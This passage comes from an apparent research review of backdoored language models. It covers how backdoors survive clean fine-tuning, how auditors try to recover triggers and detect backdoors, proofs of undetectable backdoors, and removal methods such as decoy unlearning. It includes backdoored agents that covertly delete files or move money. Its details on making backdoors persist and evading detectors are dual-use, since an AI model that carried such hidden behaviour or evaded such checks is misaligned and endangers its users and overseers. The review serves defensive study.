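Reducing conflict with clean training does not guarantee a working backdoor. In spam detection, when the poisoned and clean emails came from the same collection, the backdoor from plain poisoning still worked 97.1% of the time, but the model's score on ordinary emails fell from 99.0 to 41.0. The conflict-aware method kept that score at 98.8, but its backdoor worked only 0.4% of the time. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the signs of spam are so obvious that a backdoor can hardly override them.

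### Gradient similarity in newer models

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested the same idea in small models that generate text. They used cosine similarity, which divides the inner product of two gradients by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The gradients in the two-weight example have a cosine similarity of about −0.45.

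In one comparison, two backdoors initially worked 100% of the time on a task of judging film reviews. One had a gradient similarity of 0.20 with clean training on the same task, and its success rate fell to 70% after that training. The other had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

The direction of this result fits the theory, but two backdoors are too few to establish a relationship. Both similarities were also positive, so the first-order formula predicts that clean training would strengthen both backdoors. The mismatch may arise partly because Cui and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the output of the model's last layer rather than all the weights, and two gradients can agree there but conflict elsewhere in the model.

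The backdoors also had different triggers, which could themselves affect persistence. A third backdoor, which the researchers designed for strength without considering gradient similarity, kept a 91% success rate after the same clean training in the same model. Most of the 30-point gap could therefore close without deliberate gradient alignment. But this backdoor's success rate fell to 15% after further training that included mathematics and programming, while the high-similarity backdoor's stayed at 99%.

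In another of their experiments, after training on mathematics and programming, a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged reviews with only 81% accuracy, and the high-similarity backdoor worked 67% of the time. When the researchers mixed clean review examples into that training, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked 100% of the time. The clean examples that helped the model retain its ordinary ability also seem to have preserved the backdoor.

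Most of this evidence comes from one sentiment task. Cui and colleagues also installed a high-similarity backdoor using mathematics problems, and it survived completely. They did not report a low-similarity backdoor for comparison, so the result does not show that similarity was why it survived. *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a related result for models that match images with text, but only for a single step of clean training at a sufficiently small learning rate.

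### A test on coding agents

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* applies the first-order formula to agents that repair software. The researchers measured two properties before clean training. Strength is higher when the backdoor loss is lower. Compatibility is how far the clean gradient points along the backdoor gradient, which would be −0.5 in the two-weight example.

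Researchers made variants of one backdoored model to test the effects of strength and compatibility separately, though they could separate the two properties only approximately. As strength increased, attack success after clean fine-tuning rose from 23% to as much as 95%. Success also generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

A backdoor's initial success rate can be a poor predictor of how long it will last, partly because backdoors with similar success rates can differ in strength. One model may give the hidden behaviour a probability of 99% and another 99.999%. Both will score about 100% in a test, but the first model's backdoor loss is a thousand times higher. Such differences may be one reason the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' pretraining tests faded at different speeds.

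The study also compared models of different sizes. For each size, the table shows an ordinary backdoor and one the researchers altered to increase both properties.

| Model size and backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | Attack success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B, ordinary | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30B, ordinary | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |
| 3B, altered | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% |
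| 7B, altered | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30B, altered | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% |

At each model size, the altered backdoor lasted better than the ordinary one, as the theory predicts. Among the ordinary backdoors, the one in the 7B model was the strongest, conflicted least with clean training and survived best. Among the altered backdoors, the one in the 30B model was the strongest and most compatible with clean training, but the model kept only half as much of it as the 7B model kept of its own. Either the measurements are not comparable across models or another factor also affects how well a backdoor lasts. The altered backdoors also faded, even though their compatibility with clean training was positive.

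The researchers also adapted Cui and colleagues' approach to a coding agent. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor. With 100 test prompts for each, the 12-point difference is less than two standard errors, so the result is weak evidence that the approach works outside sentiment classification.

### What the first-order account leaves out

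The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands. In the coding agents, the ordinary backdoors started with losses below 0.0001. A loss that close to its minimum of zero usually has a very small gradient, so the formula predicts that the first clean step will have almost no effect, whether or not the gradients conflict. Yet 3,000 steps reduced attack success from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Most of that drop must have come later, after the weights and both gradients had changed. The formula still applies at each new point, but little can be inferred about the later gradients from a measurement at the start.

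Cui and colleagues derive a limit on how much the backdoor loss can rise over a full fine-tuning run. The limit includes a term that grows with the square of the total change in the weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights a lot, the limit therefore doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will last, even when the gradients are perfectly aligned.

The terms that the formula ignores may matter in practice, and they could help explain why raising the learning rate in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* sped up removal by a much larger factor than the rate increased. If the learning rate triples, a term proportional to $\eta^2$ becomes nine times as large, although the combined effect over many steps need not scale that simply. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale the change to each weight, so the model does not move exactly along the clean gradient.

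The account also doesn't explain why some backdoors return during clean training. For the backdoor loss to fall again, clean steps must start moving the weights in a direction that reduces it. The formula allows this but doesn't predict when it will happen.

The backdoor loss measures only the model's output, and *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) warns that the internal features behind a backdoor may remain after it stops working. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem, mainly in image classifiers. After brief retraining that included a few poisoned examples, several models that had seemed clean regained attack success rates above 80% in most tests. The same retraining had little effect on models that had never had a backdoor.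 So even when the backdoor loss is high, a small change to the weights can be enough to make the backdoor work again.

Findings on forgetting seem to conflict over whether similarity between tasks protects a backdoor. Cui and colleagues cite work showing that a model forgets an old task less when the new one is similar, but Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that closer alignment between tasks makes forgetting worse. These findings may concern different kinds of similarity. When two tasks use the same internal features, learning one can reinforce the other if both call for the same response, but will tend to overwrite it if they call for different responses.

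### Does model size matter?

Results conflict on whether larger models keep backdoors better. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept stronger backdoors from pretraining on average, but in the *Sleeper Agents* replication an 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor better than 70-billion-parameter ones. The same group later tested Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found at most a weak advantage for the larger ones, which disappeared at a higher learning rate.

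In Cui and colleagues' experiments, plain backdoors faded more in the larger models. Attack success fell from 100% to 70% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 87% to 4% in one with 1 billion, and from 46% to zero in one with 1.5 billion. The larger models had weaker backdoors to begin with, so initial strength could explain the pattern just as well as size.

The coding agents showed no clear trend with model size either. In an earlier version of that experiment, the datasets overlapped, and the 3B model kept more of its backdoor than the 7B model. After the researchers removed the overlap, the 7B model kept more. An apparent effect of size can therefore depend on how researchers divide the data.

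### Does longer poisoned training help?

Longer poisoned training could make a backdoor last by strengthening it, since training can keep lowering the backdoor loss after the success rate reaches 100%. This could explain why backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* replication's 70-billion-parameter models were generally more durable after longer poisoned training, even though versions with less training already showed the hidden behaviour every time.

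But the most durable backdoor in that replication was in the model that had received the least poisoned training. In the group's later tests of 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, longer installation stopped improving durability after a certain point. Perhaps extra training adds little once the backdoor loss is very low. Researchers could test this by measuring both that loss and the attack success rate throughout installation.

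### Learned beliefs and learned responses

Hu and colleagues suggest that whether a backdoor lasts also depends on what the poison teaches. In their pretraining experiments, some poisoned documents stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. Others showed conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. After post-training, with 32 attempts allowed per request, the trigger made of ordinary text worked on 92.7% of requests in the 4-billion-parameter models trained on the statements, but on only 3.2% in those trained on the conversations. For the rare-string trigger, the rates were 10.5% and zero.

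They suggest that the model may learn a belief from the statements but only a response from the conversations. Clean post-training gives the model many new examples of how to respond, which may overwrite a learned response. It does not correct a false belief about what the trigger requires, so the model can still act on that belief when it works as an agent.

Gradients from training on ordinary conversations might conflict with a learned response but be nearly perpendicular to a learned belief. The experiment does not establish this, because the two kinds of document also differed in format. None of the poisoned conversations used the finished agents' format, so the models may have failed to carry the response over to it. With the rare-string trigger, the poisoned conversations produced a success rate of at most 1% at every stage and model size, so the models may never have learned that backdoor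 well enough for post-training to remove it.

A backdoor can also last without beginning as a stated belief. Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents learned to leak information from demonstrations alone, and their backdoor survived clean fine-tuning. Those agents used tools in much the same way throughout, so a change of format could explain part of the gap that Hu and colleagues found. To separate the explanations, researchers could match the formats and ask the fine-tuned models what the trigger means. If a model could state the rule but no longer acted on it, fine-tuning would have removed the response without removing the belief.

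## Can a backdoor be found without its trigger?

Researchers can sometimes recover a working trigger from a model without knowing it in advance. Nearly all the successes involve strong backdoors triggered by fixed strings in models with at most 14 billion parameters.

An auditor who receives a model from a stranger doesn't know the trigger, the hidden behaviour or whether there is a backdoor at all. They could test a known trigger directly, or search for inputs that produce a known behaviour. With neither, they have to try huge numbers of inputs without knowing which outputs would reveal a backdoor or when to stop.

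The search is somewhat easier than one might expect from the number of possible triggers, because an approximate trigger often works. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, installed a backdoor with a fixed trigger in three families of models, then tried random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, and the third family was less responsive.

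Auditors have four main ways to narrow the search.

| Approach | Access it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for inputs that change behaviour | Running the model many times, usually with its weights | The auditor can measure how suspicious an output is |
| Drawing out memorised training text | Running the model and reading its internal values | The model has memorised some poisoned examples |
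| Reading internal activations | Internal values, plus sample inputs for comparison | Triggered inputs look different inside the model |
| Comparing weights | The model's weights and those of an earlier version | The earlier version is clean, and the trigger left a measurable change |

### Searching for inputs that change behaviour

Trigger inversion works backwards from a behaviour to the input that causes it. Software starts with a candidate string, measures how far it pushes the model towards a suspicious output, changes a few tokens and keeps any improvement. With access to the weights, it can use gradients to choose which tokens to change. An auditor testing a classifier with ten categories can treat each category in turn as the possible hidden behaviour, but a language model has no such short list of outputs.

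In a 2024 competition, teams tried this kind of search with a lot of help. For *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) trained five versions of Llama 2 7B on preference data, a quarter of it poisoned. Each model complied with harmful requests when its own secret string followed the request. The teams knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did, and they had a scoring model that rated how safe each answer was.

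The organisers added up the average safety ratings for the five models, so a lower total meant a more effective set of strings. The total was 12.0 with no triggers and −37.7 with the real triggers. The best of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4. One entrant found one trigger exactly and all but the last character of another.

The top two teams compared token embeddings across all five models. The models shared a common origin but had different triggers, so the tokens whose embeddings differed most were good candidates for trigger tokens. An auditor rarely has access to several related models, and Rando and colleagues recommended that future work look for methods that don't need them.

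The winning team also found a string for one model that produced more harmful answers than the real trigger but shared no tokens with it. An auditor who found such a string would have found a real weakness, but not necessarily one that somebody had planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem from a multi-year US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. Clean models often learned false shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and these "natural trojans" caused false alarms.

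Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme, especially as models grew, but it needs a lot of computation. Reese and colleagues still regard large language models as an unsolved problem. In one round, the top four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones. When evaluators tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than chance. In an earlier round on question-answering models, performance had dropped only slightly in the same kind of test, so results on one set of models may be a poor guide to results on another.

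### Drawing out memorised training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gets the model to reproduce its own poisoned examples, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary for the trigger. The scanner relies on two observations. First, language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models the team examined reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Second, a trigger changes how a backdoored model processes a prompt, and some of these changes can be measured without knowing the hidden behaviour.

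The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, so the model makes up a message and a reply. It does this with 510 combinations of settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses tokens.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts each short candidate from those pieces in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the effect and keeps the ten most suspicious.
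4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any candidate changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

The score in the third step is an average over the set of ordinary prompts $P$:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $p$ is a prompt, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. A low score suggests that the candidate may be a trigger. The attention term is low when the model's attention heads pass little information from the candidate to the prompt's tokens, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The entropy term is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable, and the divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

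Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The hidden behaviours came from *Sleeper Agents*. Forty-one models repeated a fixed hostile phrase, and six wrote insecure code.

| Hidden behaviour and model | Models detected |
|---|---|
| Phrase, Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Phrase, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
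| Phrase, Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Phrase, Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Phrase, two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code, Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

Altogether, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the phrase, or 88%, and five of the six with insecure code. On average, between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the behaviour. BAIT, an existing method that tries to reconstruct the hidden output instead of the trigger, came fairly close to the scanner on two of the model families. It scored 92% on Phi-4-mini, compared with the scanner's 100%, and 77% on Llama, compared with 83%. But BAIT works only for fixed outputs.

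The scanner missed five of the phrase models. In two Llama models, the second step failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three models, the third step ranked pieces of the hostile phrase above the trigger. The scanner counted these three as clean, but an auditor who read the candidates might well have become suspicious. The second step also caused the one miss among the code models.

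The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5.5% of the time.

False alarms matter because most models that people scan are probably clean. Suppose one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of those but also flags 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. But this scanner supplies a candidate trigger with each alarm, which the auditor can check by hand.

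The tests were also favourable to the method. Half of the training examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. All the backdoors came from supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether a model would leak a few hundred poisoned documents from its pretraining data. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that they focused on fixed triggers and that other kinds remain untested.

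The scanner depends partly on knowing the hidden behaviour, although its developers describe it as needing no such knowledge. Its final step tested for the repeated phrase by measuring whether answers to different questions became alike, and for insecure code by measuring whether the rate of vulnerabilities at least doubled. The developers also weighted the three signals differently for the two behaviours. To find an agent that leaks passwords, for example, an auditor would probably have to think of that possibility and design a suitable measure.

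### Reading internal activations

Activations are the values a model computes as it processes an input. Methods that read them usually check whether a particular input has set off a backdoor, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to finding an unknown trigger.

A linear probe is one of the simplest. In one TrojAI study, the researchers took the activations at the last token of each input, averaged them separately for inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that did not, and subtracted one average from the other. If the averages are $\mu_{\text{on}}$ and $\mu_{\text{off}}$, the score for a new input with activations $h$ is

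$$s(h)=(\mu_{\text{on}}-\mu_{\text{off}})\cdot h,$$

and a high score suggests that the backdoor is active.

The researchers trained probes to detect the backdoors in 40 language models and scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the median AUROC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the test results. The scores fell into two groups, with means of 0.998 and 0.865. A backdoor's group depended mostly on how the poisoned examples had presented the hidden response.

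Most probes reached their full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers. They worked equally well when the clean inputs ended with the last word of the trigger, so they weren't just recognising that word. However, training such a probe requires labelled examples of the backdoor in action, and someone who has those already knows the trigger.

Anomaly detectors learn what a model's activations look like on ordinary inputs and flag activations that look unusual. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), several such detectors exceeded an AUROC of 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but did worse on a more complex, context-dependent trigger.

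Researchers can test such detectors on the public Gaperon models, whose inner workings have already been studied. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. For each of two harmless triggers, they scattered 25,600 poisoned texts through the data, each appearing only once. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the middle one and 99.3% in the largest. The German trigger was almost as reliable.

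Godey and colleagues released the Gaperon models and their training data so that others could study detection. Most other test models acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, often from data with a high proportion of poison. Gaperon's backdoors come from poisoned text that made up a tiny share of the pretraining data, which is closer to what an attacker who planted text on the web might achieve. The hidden behaviour is also harmless, so a detector that checks only for harmful output would miss it. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not include Gaperon in their tests.

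Studies of these models give some reason to doubt anomaly detection. Lasnier and colleagues warn that if other pretraining backdoors also reuse a model's normal mechanisms, methods that look for abnormal activations could miss them. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that probes trained to identify the language of a text still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, although the model was about to switch to French. A monitor for French would therefore detect the switch only near the end of the computation.

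Unsupervised tools for interpreting activations have had mixed results. The TrojAI researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, on a model with a known trigger. They saw differences between triggered and ordinary inputs, but similar differences appeared with harmless words, so they couldn't conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues did find features representing the backdoors in Gaperon, but they also knew the triggers.

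### Comparing weights with an earlier version

If an auditor has the original model that was fine-tuned to make the suspect one, subtracting the original weights from the suspect model's weights shows exactly what fine-tuning changed. Most of the change relates to the model's ordinary task, and it is difficult to separate out any part that relates to a trigger.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect model. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the list of numbers $x_k$ that represents the token when it reaches a given layer of the trusted earlier model. If $\Delta W$ is the change in a set of weights, then

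$$\sigma(k)=\lVert\Delta W x_k\rVert$$

measures how strongly the change acts on that token. This number alone is a poor guide, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78.

Khilar therefore compares each token's value with the values found in several clean fine-tuned models:

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

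where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. A high $z$ means that the suspect's training affected the token unusually strongly. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the top candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger.

The method needs a trusted original model and about six clean models fine-tuned from it. It would not help with a backdoor from pretraining, because the original would have it too. The models in the main test had fewer than 500 million parameters, and all the backdoors involved one artificial question-answering task. Khilar also tested attackers who knew how the method worked, and some of them defeated it.

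Differences in ordinary training can look like backdoors too. An early version of the detector flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the six and still detected the backdoored models in that test.

Backdoors may be much harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites a detector for backdoored adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Reese and colleagues likewise found that the accuracy of weight analysis declines sharply on large, complex models. They found that the method is fast and works best on small models when clean and backdoored examples are available for comparison.

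### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable, but not for language models that acquire them through ordinary training. The proofs compare two ways of producing a model, one honest and one that adds a backdoor. If a detector $D$ outputs 1 when it thinks a model $M$ has a backdoor, its advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[D(M)=1\mid M\text{ backdoored}]-\Pr[D(M)=1\mid M\text{ clean}]\right|,$$

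the gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if this advantage is negligible for every detector that runs in a reasonable time. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for detectors that can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for those that can read all the weights.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved the first results on this question in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They showed that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer could add a backdoor to any classifier. Without the secret key, someone who can only query the classifiers could not feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. This guarantee does not cover an auditor who can inspect the weights.

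Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box results apply to two much simpler kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data but tampers with the random numbers it uses. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. The researchers thought that backdoors from poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense, because known methods can find statistical traces of poisoning.

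Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the white-box result to deeper networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. They proved a limit $\varepsilon$ on the advantage of any detector, so

$$\text{detection rate}\le\text{false-alarm rate}+\varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ were 0.05, a detector that flagged 1% of clean models could catch at most 6% of backdoored ones, however much computation it used.

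This proof covers only networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and whose other layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Unlike the backdoors in language models, this one lets the attacker change any input substantially with hardly any effect on the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, others cannot feasibly do this.

One theoretical result does cover language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works while preserving what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the technique is far from practical, and that even the clean models in this result must contain programs hidden this way, which ordinary language models don't. For modern networks with ordinary weights, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*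 (2026) only conjectures that detecting its backdoor is infeasible, because nobody knows the exact distribution of weights that training produces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies a setting closer to ordinary poisoning and reaches a more hopeful result. The attacker can influence training only by labelling examples as triggered or not, according to a secret rule. If training on $m$ such examples installs the rule, a defender with $m$ labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a model that also follows it, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. If the attacker's backdoor fails on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of triggered inputs and activates on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the others, the defender's copy meets the same limits.

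Kaneko compared two secret rules in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule was learnable, and the attacker's success rose together with the defender's ability to reconstruct it. The other relied on a problem thought to be computationally hard, and neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

The proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and has as many representative labelled examples as the attacker used. An auditor who has only the finished model has no such examples unless they can get the model to leak them.

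## Can a backdoor be removed?

Researchers can often stop a backdoor from working, sometimes without knowing its trigger, but no available test can prove that it is gone. The best recent methods cut attack success rates from over 80% to a few per cent in their developers' own experiments. Most of those experiments did not check whether the backdoor could come back.

### Stopping, erasing and keeping the model useful

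A defender wants to stop the hidden behaviour, erase its association with the trigger, and keep the model useful. A method can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others.

Software can stop the behaviour without changing the model. *CleanGen* (2024) describes software that checks each token as the model generates it. Backdoored models give the attacker's words unusually high probabilities, so the software replaces suspicious tokens with ones from a second model. The backdoor stays in the weights and works again whenever someone runs the model without the software.

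It is harder to confirm that a backdoor has been erased. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports an attempt to revive backdoors by retraining cleaned versions of a model that answers questions about images. After defences based on pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, retraining on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly after the paper's own method, which removes particular directions of change from the weights. The comparison did not include a model that had never had a backdoor, so some of the rise could come from learning the backdoor afresh rather than reviving the old one.

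A silenced backdoor can be dangerous even if nobody retrains the model. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* describes attackers who reactivate one by sending the cleaned model specially altered inputs. Zhu and colleagues designed their defence to counter such attackers.

A removal method should also leave clean models useful, since a cautious user may apply it to a model that never had a backdoor. *Plato's Form* (2026) applies its method to clean models and reports that they performed as well as before.

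### Clean fine-tuning, pruning and mixing

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on clean data. Pruning sets selected weights to zero or removes whole neurons, the small units of a network. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that neurons that stay almost inactive on clean text may belong to a backdoor, which makes them candidates for removal. Some researchers also try quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory and might disturb a backdoor as a side effect.

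*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared several defenses on Llama 3.1 8B models with backdoors that switched off refusals. For each of three kinds of trigger, the table shows the share of 99 harmful requests containing the trigger that the models did not refuse. GPT-4o scored the models' general helpfulness from 0 to 10. BEEAR, an earlier method, searches for a change to the model's internal activations that produces harmful answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite that change. The last row is the paper's own method, which uses a second backdoor as a decoy.

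| Treatment | Inserted string | Writing style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Quantization | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Decoy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

Fine-tuning on refusals worked fairly well against one trigger but hardly at all against another. BEEAR nearly stopped the backdoor triggered by an inserted string, but it left that model almost useless, with a helpfulness score of 1.6. Pruning had little effect, though this mild version changed only about 0.15% of the model's weights. Each figure comes from a single run.

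Clean fine-tuning had mixed results in *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), as it did in other experiments. It lowered the average attack success rate from 96% to 41% in a Mistral model, but only from 95% to 90% in a Llama model.

Mixing combines the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model. In the simplest version, every weight becomes a weighted average:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}}=\theta_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{suspect}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}).$$

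If the attacker started from this same clean model, the bracket contains everything the attacker's fine-tuning changed. With $\lambda=0.2$, the mixed model keeps a fifth of that change, which may be too little for the backdoor to work. It also keeps only a fifth of the useful changes, so defenders usually fine-tune the mixed model on clean data. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a method of this kind, Fine-Mixing, left average attack success rates of 9% to 27%, depending on the model.

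Merging a suspect model with a clean one requires a trustworthy model with the same design, which may not exist if the backdoor came from pretraining. *Lethe* (2025) proposes creating one by training a second model on a small clean dataset, then merging it with the suspect model.

### Unlearning a known trigger

Unlearning trains a model to drop a specific behaviour, for instance by pairing a known trigger with correct answers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports removing backdoors from models that fill in masked words. The researchers recovered the trigger with their own detection method, then used it to guide further training on 512 clean prompts, with the model's own outputs as targets. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, and the average usefulness score barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56.

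Once someone has found the trigger, then, the rest can be fairly easy, but many defenders will not find it.

### Unlearning a decoy

Several groups have tried to remove a backdoor whose trigger they don't know by installing a second backdoor of their own. They chose the second trigger, so they know exactly how to train the model to unlearn it, and they hope the unknown backdoor will disappear along with it.

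Lin and colleagues call their version Locphylax. They trained suspect models to give a fixed, harmless answer to two new triggers, and added a term to the loss that made the models' internal responses to those triggers more similar. The attacker's trigger then tended to produce the new answer too. Next, they trained the models to give normal answers to the new triggers. The average attack success rate fell to 4.4%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by at most half a percentage point.

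Iwahana and colleagues used 200 examples to install a decoy backdoor that switched off refusals, then 200 more to teach the model to refuse when it saw the decoy's trigger. The plain fine-tuning in the table also taught refusals, but without a decoy, and it worked much less well, so extra practice at refusing does not explain the result. The researchers also found that the decoy and the original backdoor changed the model's activations in similar directions, especially in the middle and later layers.

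However, they assumed the defender knew what the backdoor did. When the decoy made the model insult the user and the original backdoor switched off refusals, unlearning the decoy lowered the original's success rate only from 80% to 62% in a Llama model and from 83% to 48% in a Qwen model. In a Mistral model, the rate did not fall at all. A defender could install decoys for many behaviours, but the behaviours a language model could hide are practically unlimited.

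In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) examined when removing one backdoor also removes others. They gave each model eight harmless backdoors, which changed the output's language, sentiment or capitalisation, or made the model write a fixed sentence. They then unlearned one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the switch to German or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the switch to French. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect on any of the backdoors.

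To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the model. Let $d_b^{(\ell)}$ be the average change in part $\ell$ when training removes backdoor $b$, and $d_{b'}^{(\ell)}$ the change when it removes a different backdoor $b'$. Both averages use inputs that contain the trigger for $b$. The distance between the two removals is

$$\sum_{\ell}\left|d_{b'}^{(\ell)}-d_b^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

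The remaining success rate for $b$ was lower when the distance was smaller. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put cases in the same order, was between 0.88 and 0.95 in four Llama and Qwen models. The success rate tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. This relationship helps explain the results, but a defender cannot calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor without removing that backdoor first.

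The method also worked on backdoors from pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, unlearning either of the original language-switching triggers also removed the other. However, every trigger the researchers added was a string of three uncommon words. The models may have partly learned to ignore such strings, in which case removal might spread less to a trigger of a different form.

### What happens to the original backdoor in an agent

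*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, by Huang, Puri and colleagues, is the most detailed study of what a decoy does to the original backdoor. The researchers used Qwen3 8B as an agent with simulated tools for banking, office work and daily life. Certain locations, network addresses, languages or a formal writing style triggered hidden harmful actions, such as deleting a file or transferring money.

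In each experiment, the researchers first installed a backdoor in the agent, then added a second, defensive backdoor with a different trigger and a different action. Finally, they trained the agent to unlearn the defensive backdoor, using recordings in which its trigger appeared but the agent behaved properly. They made the defender's choices without relying on knowledge of the original trigger or action.

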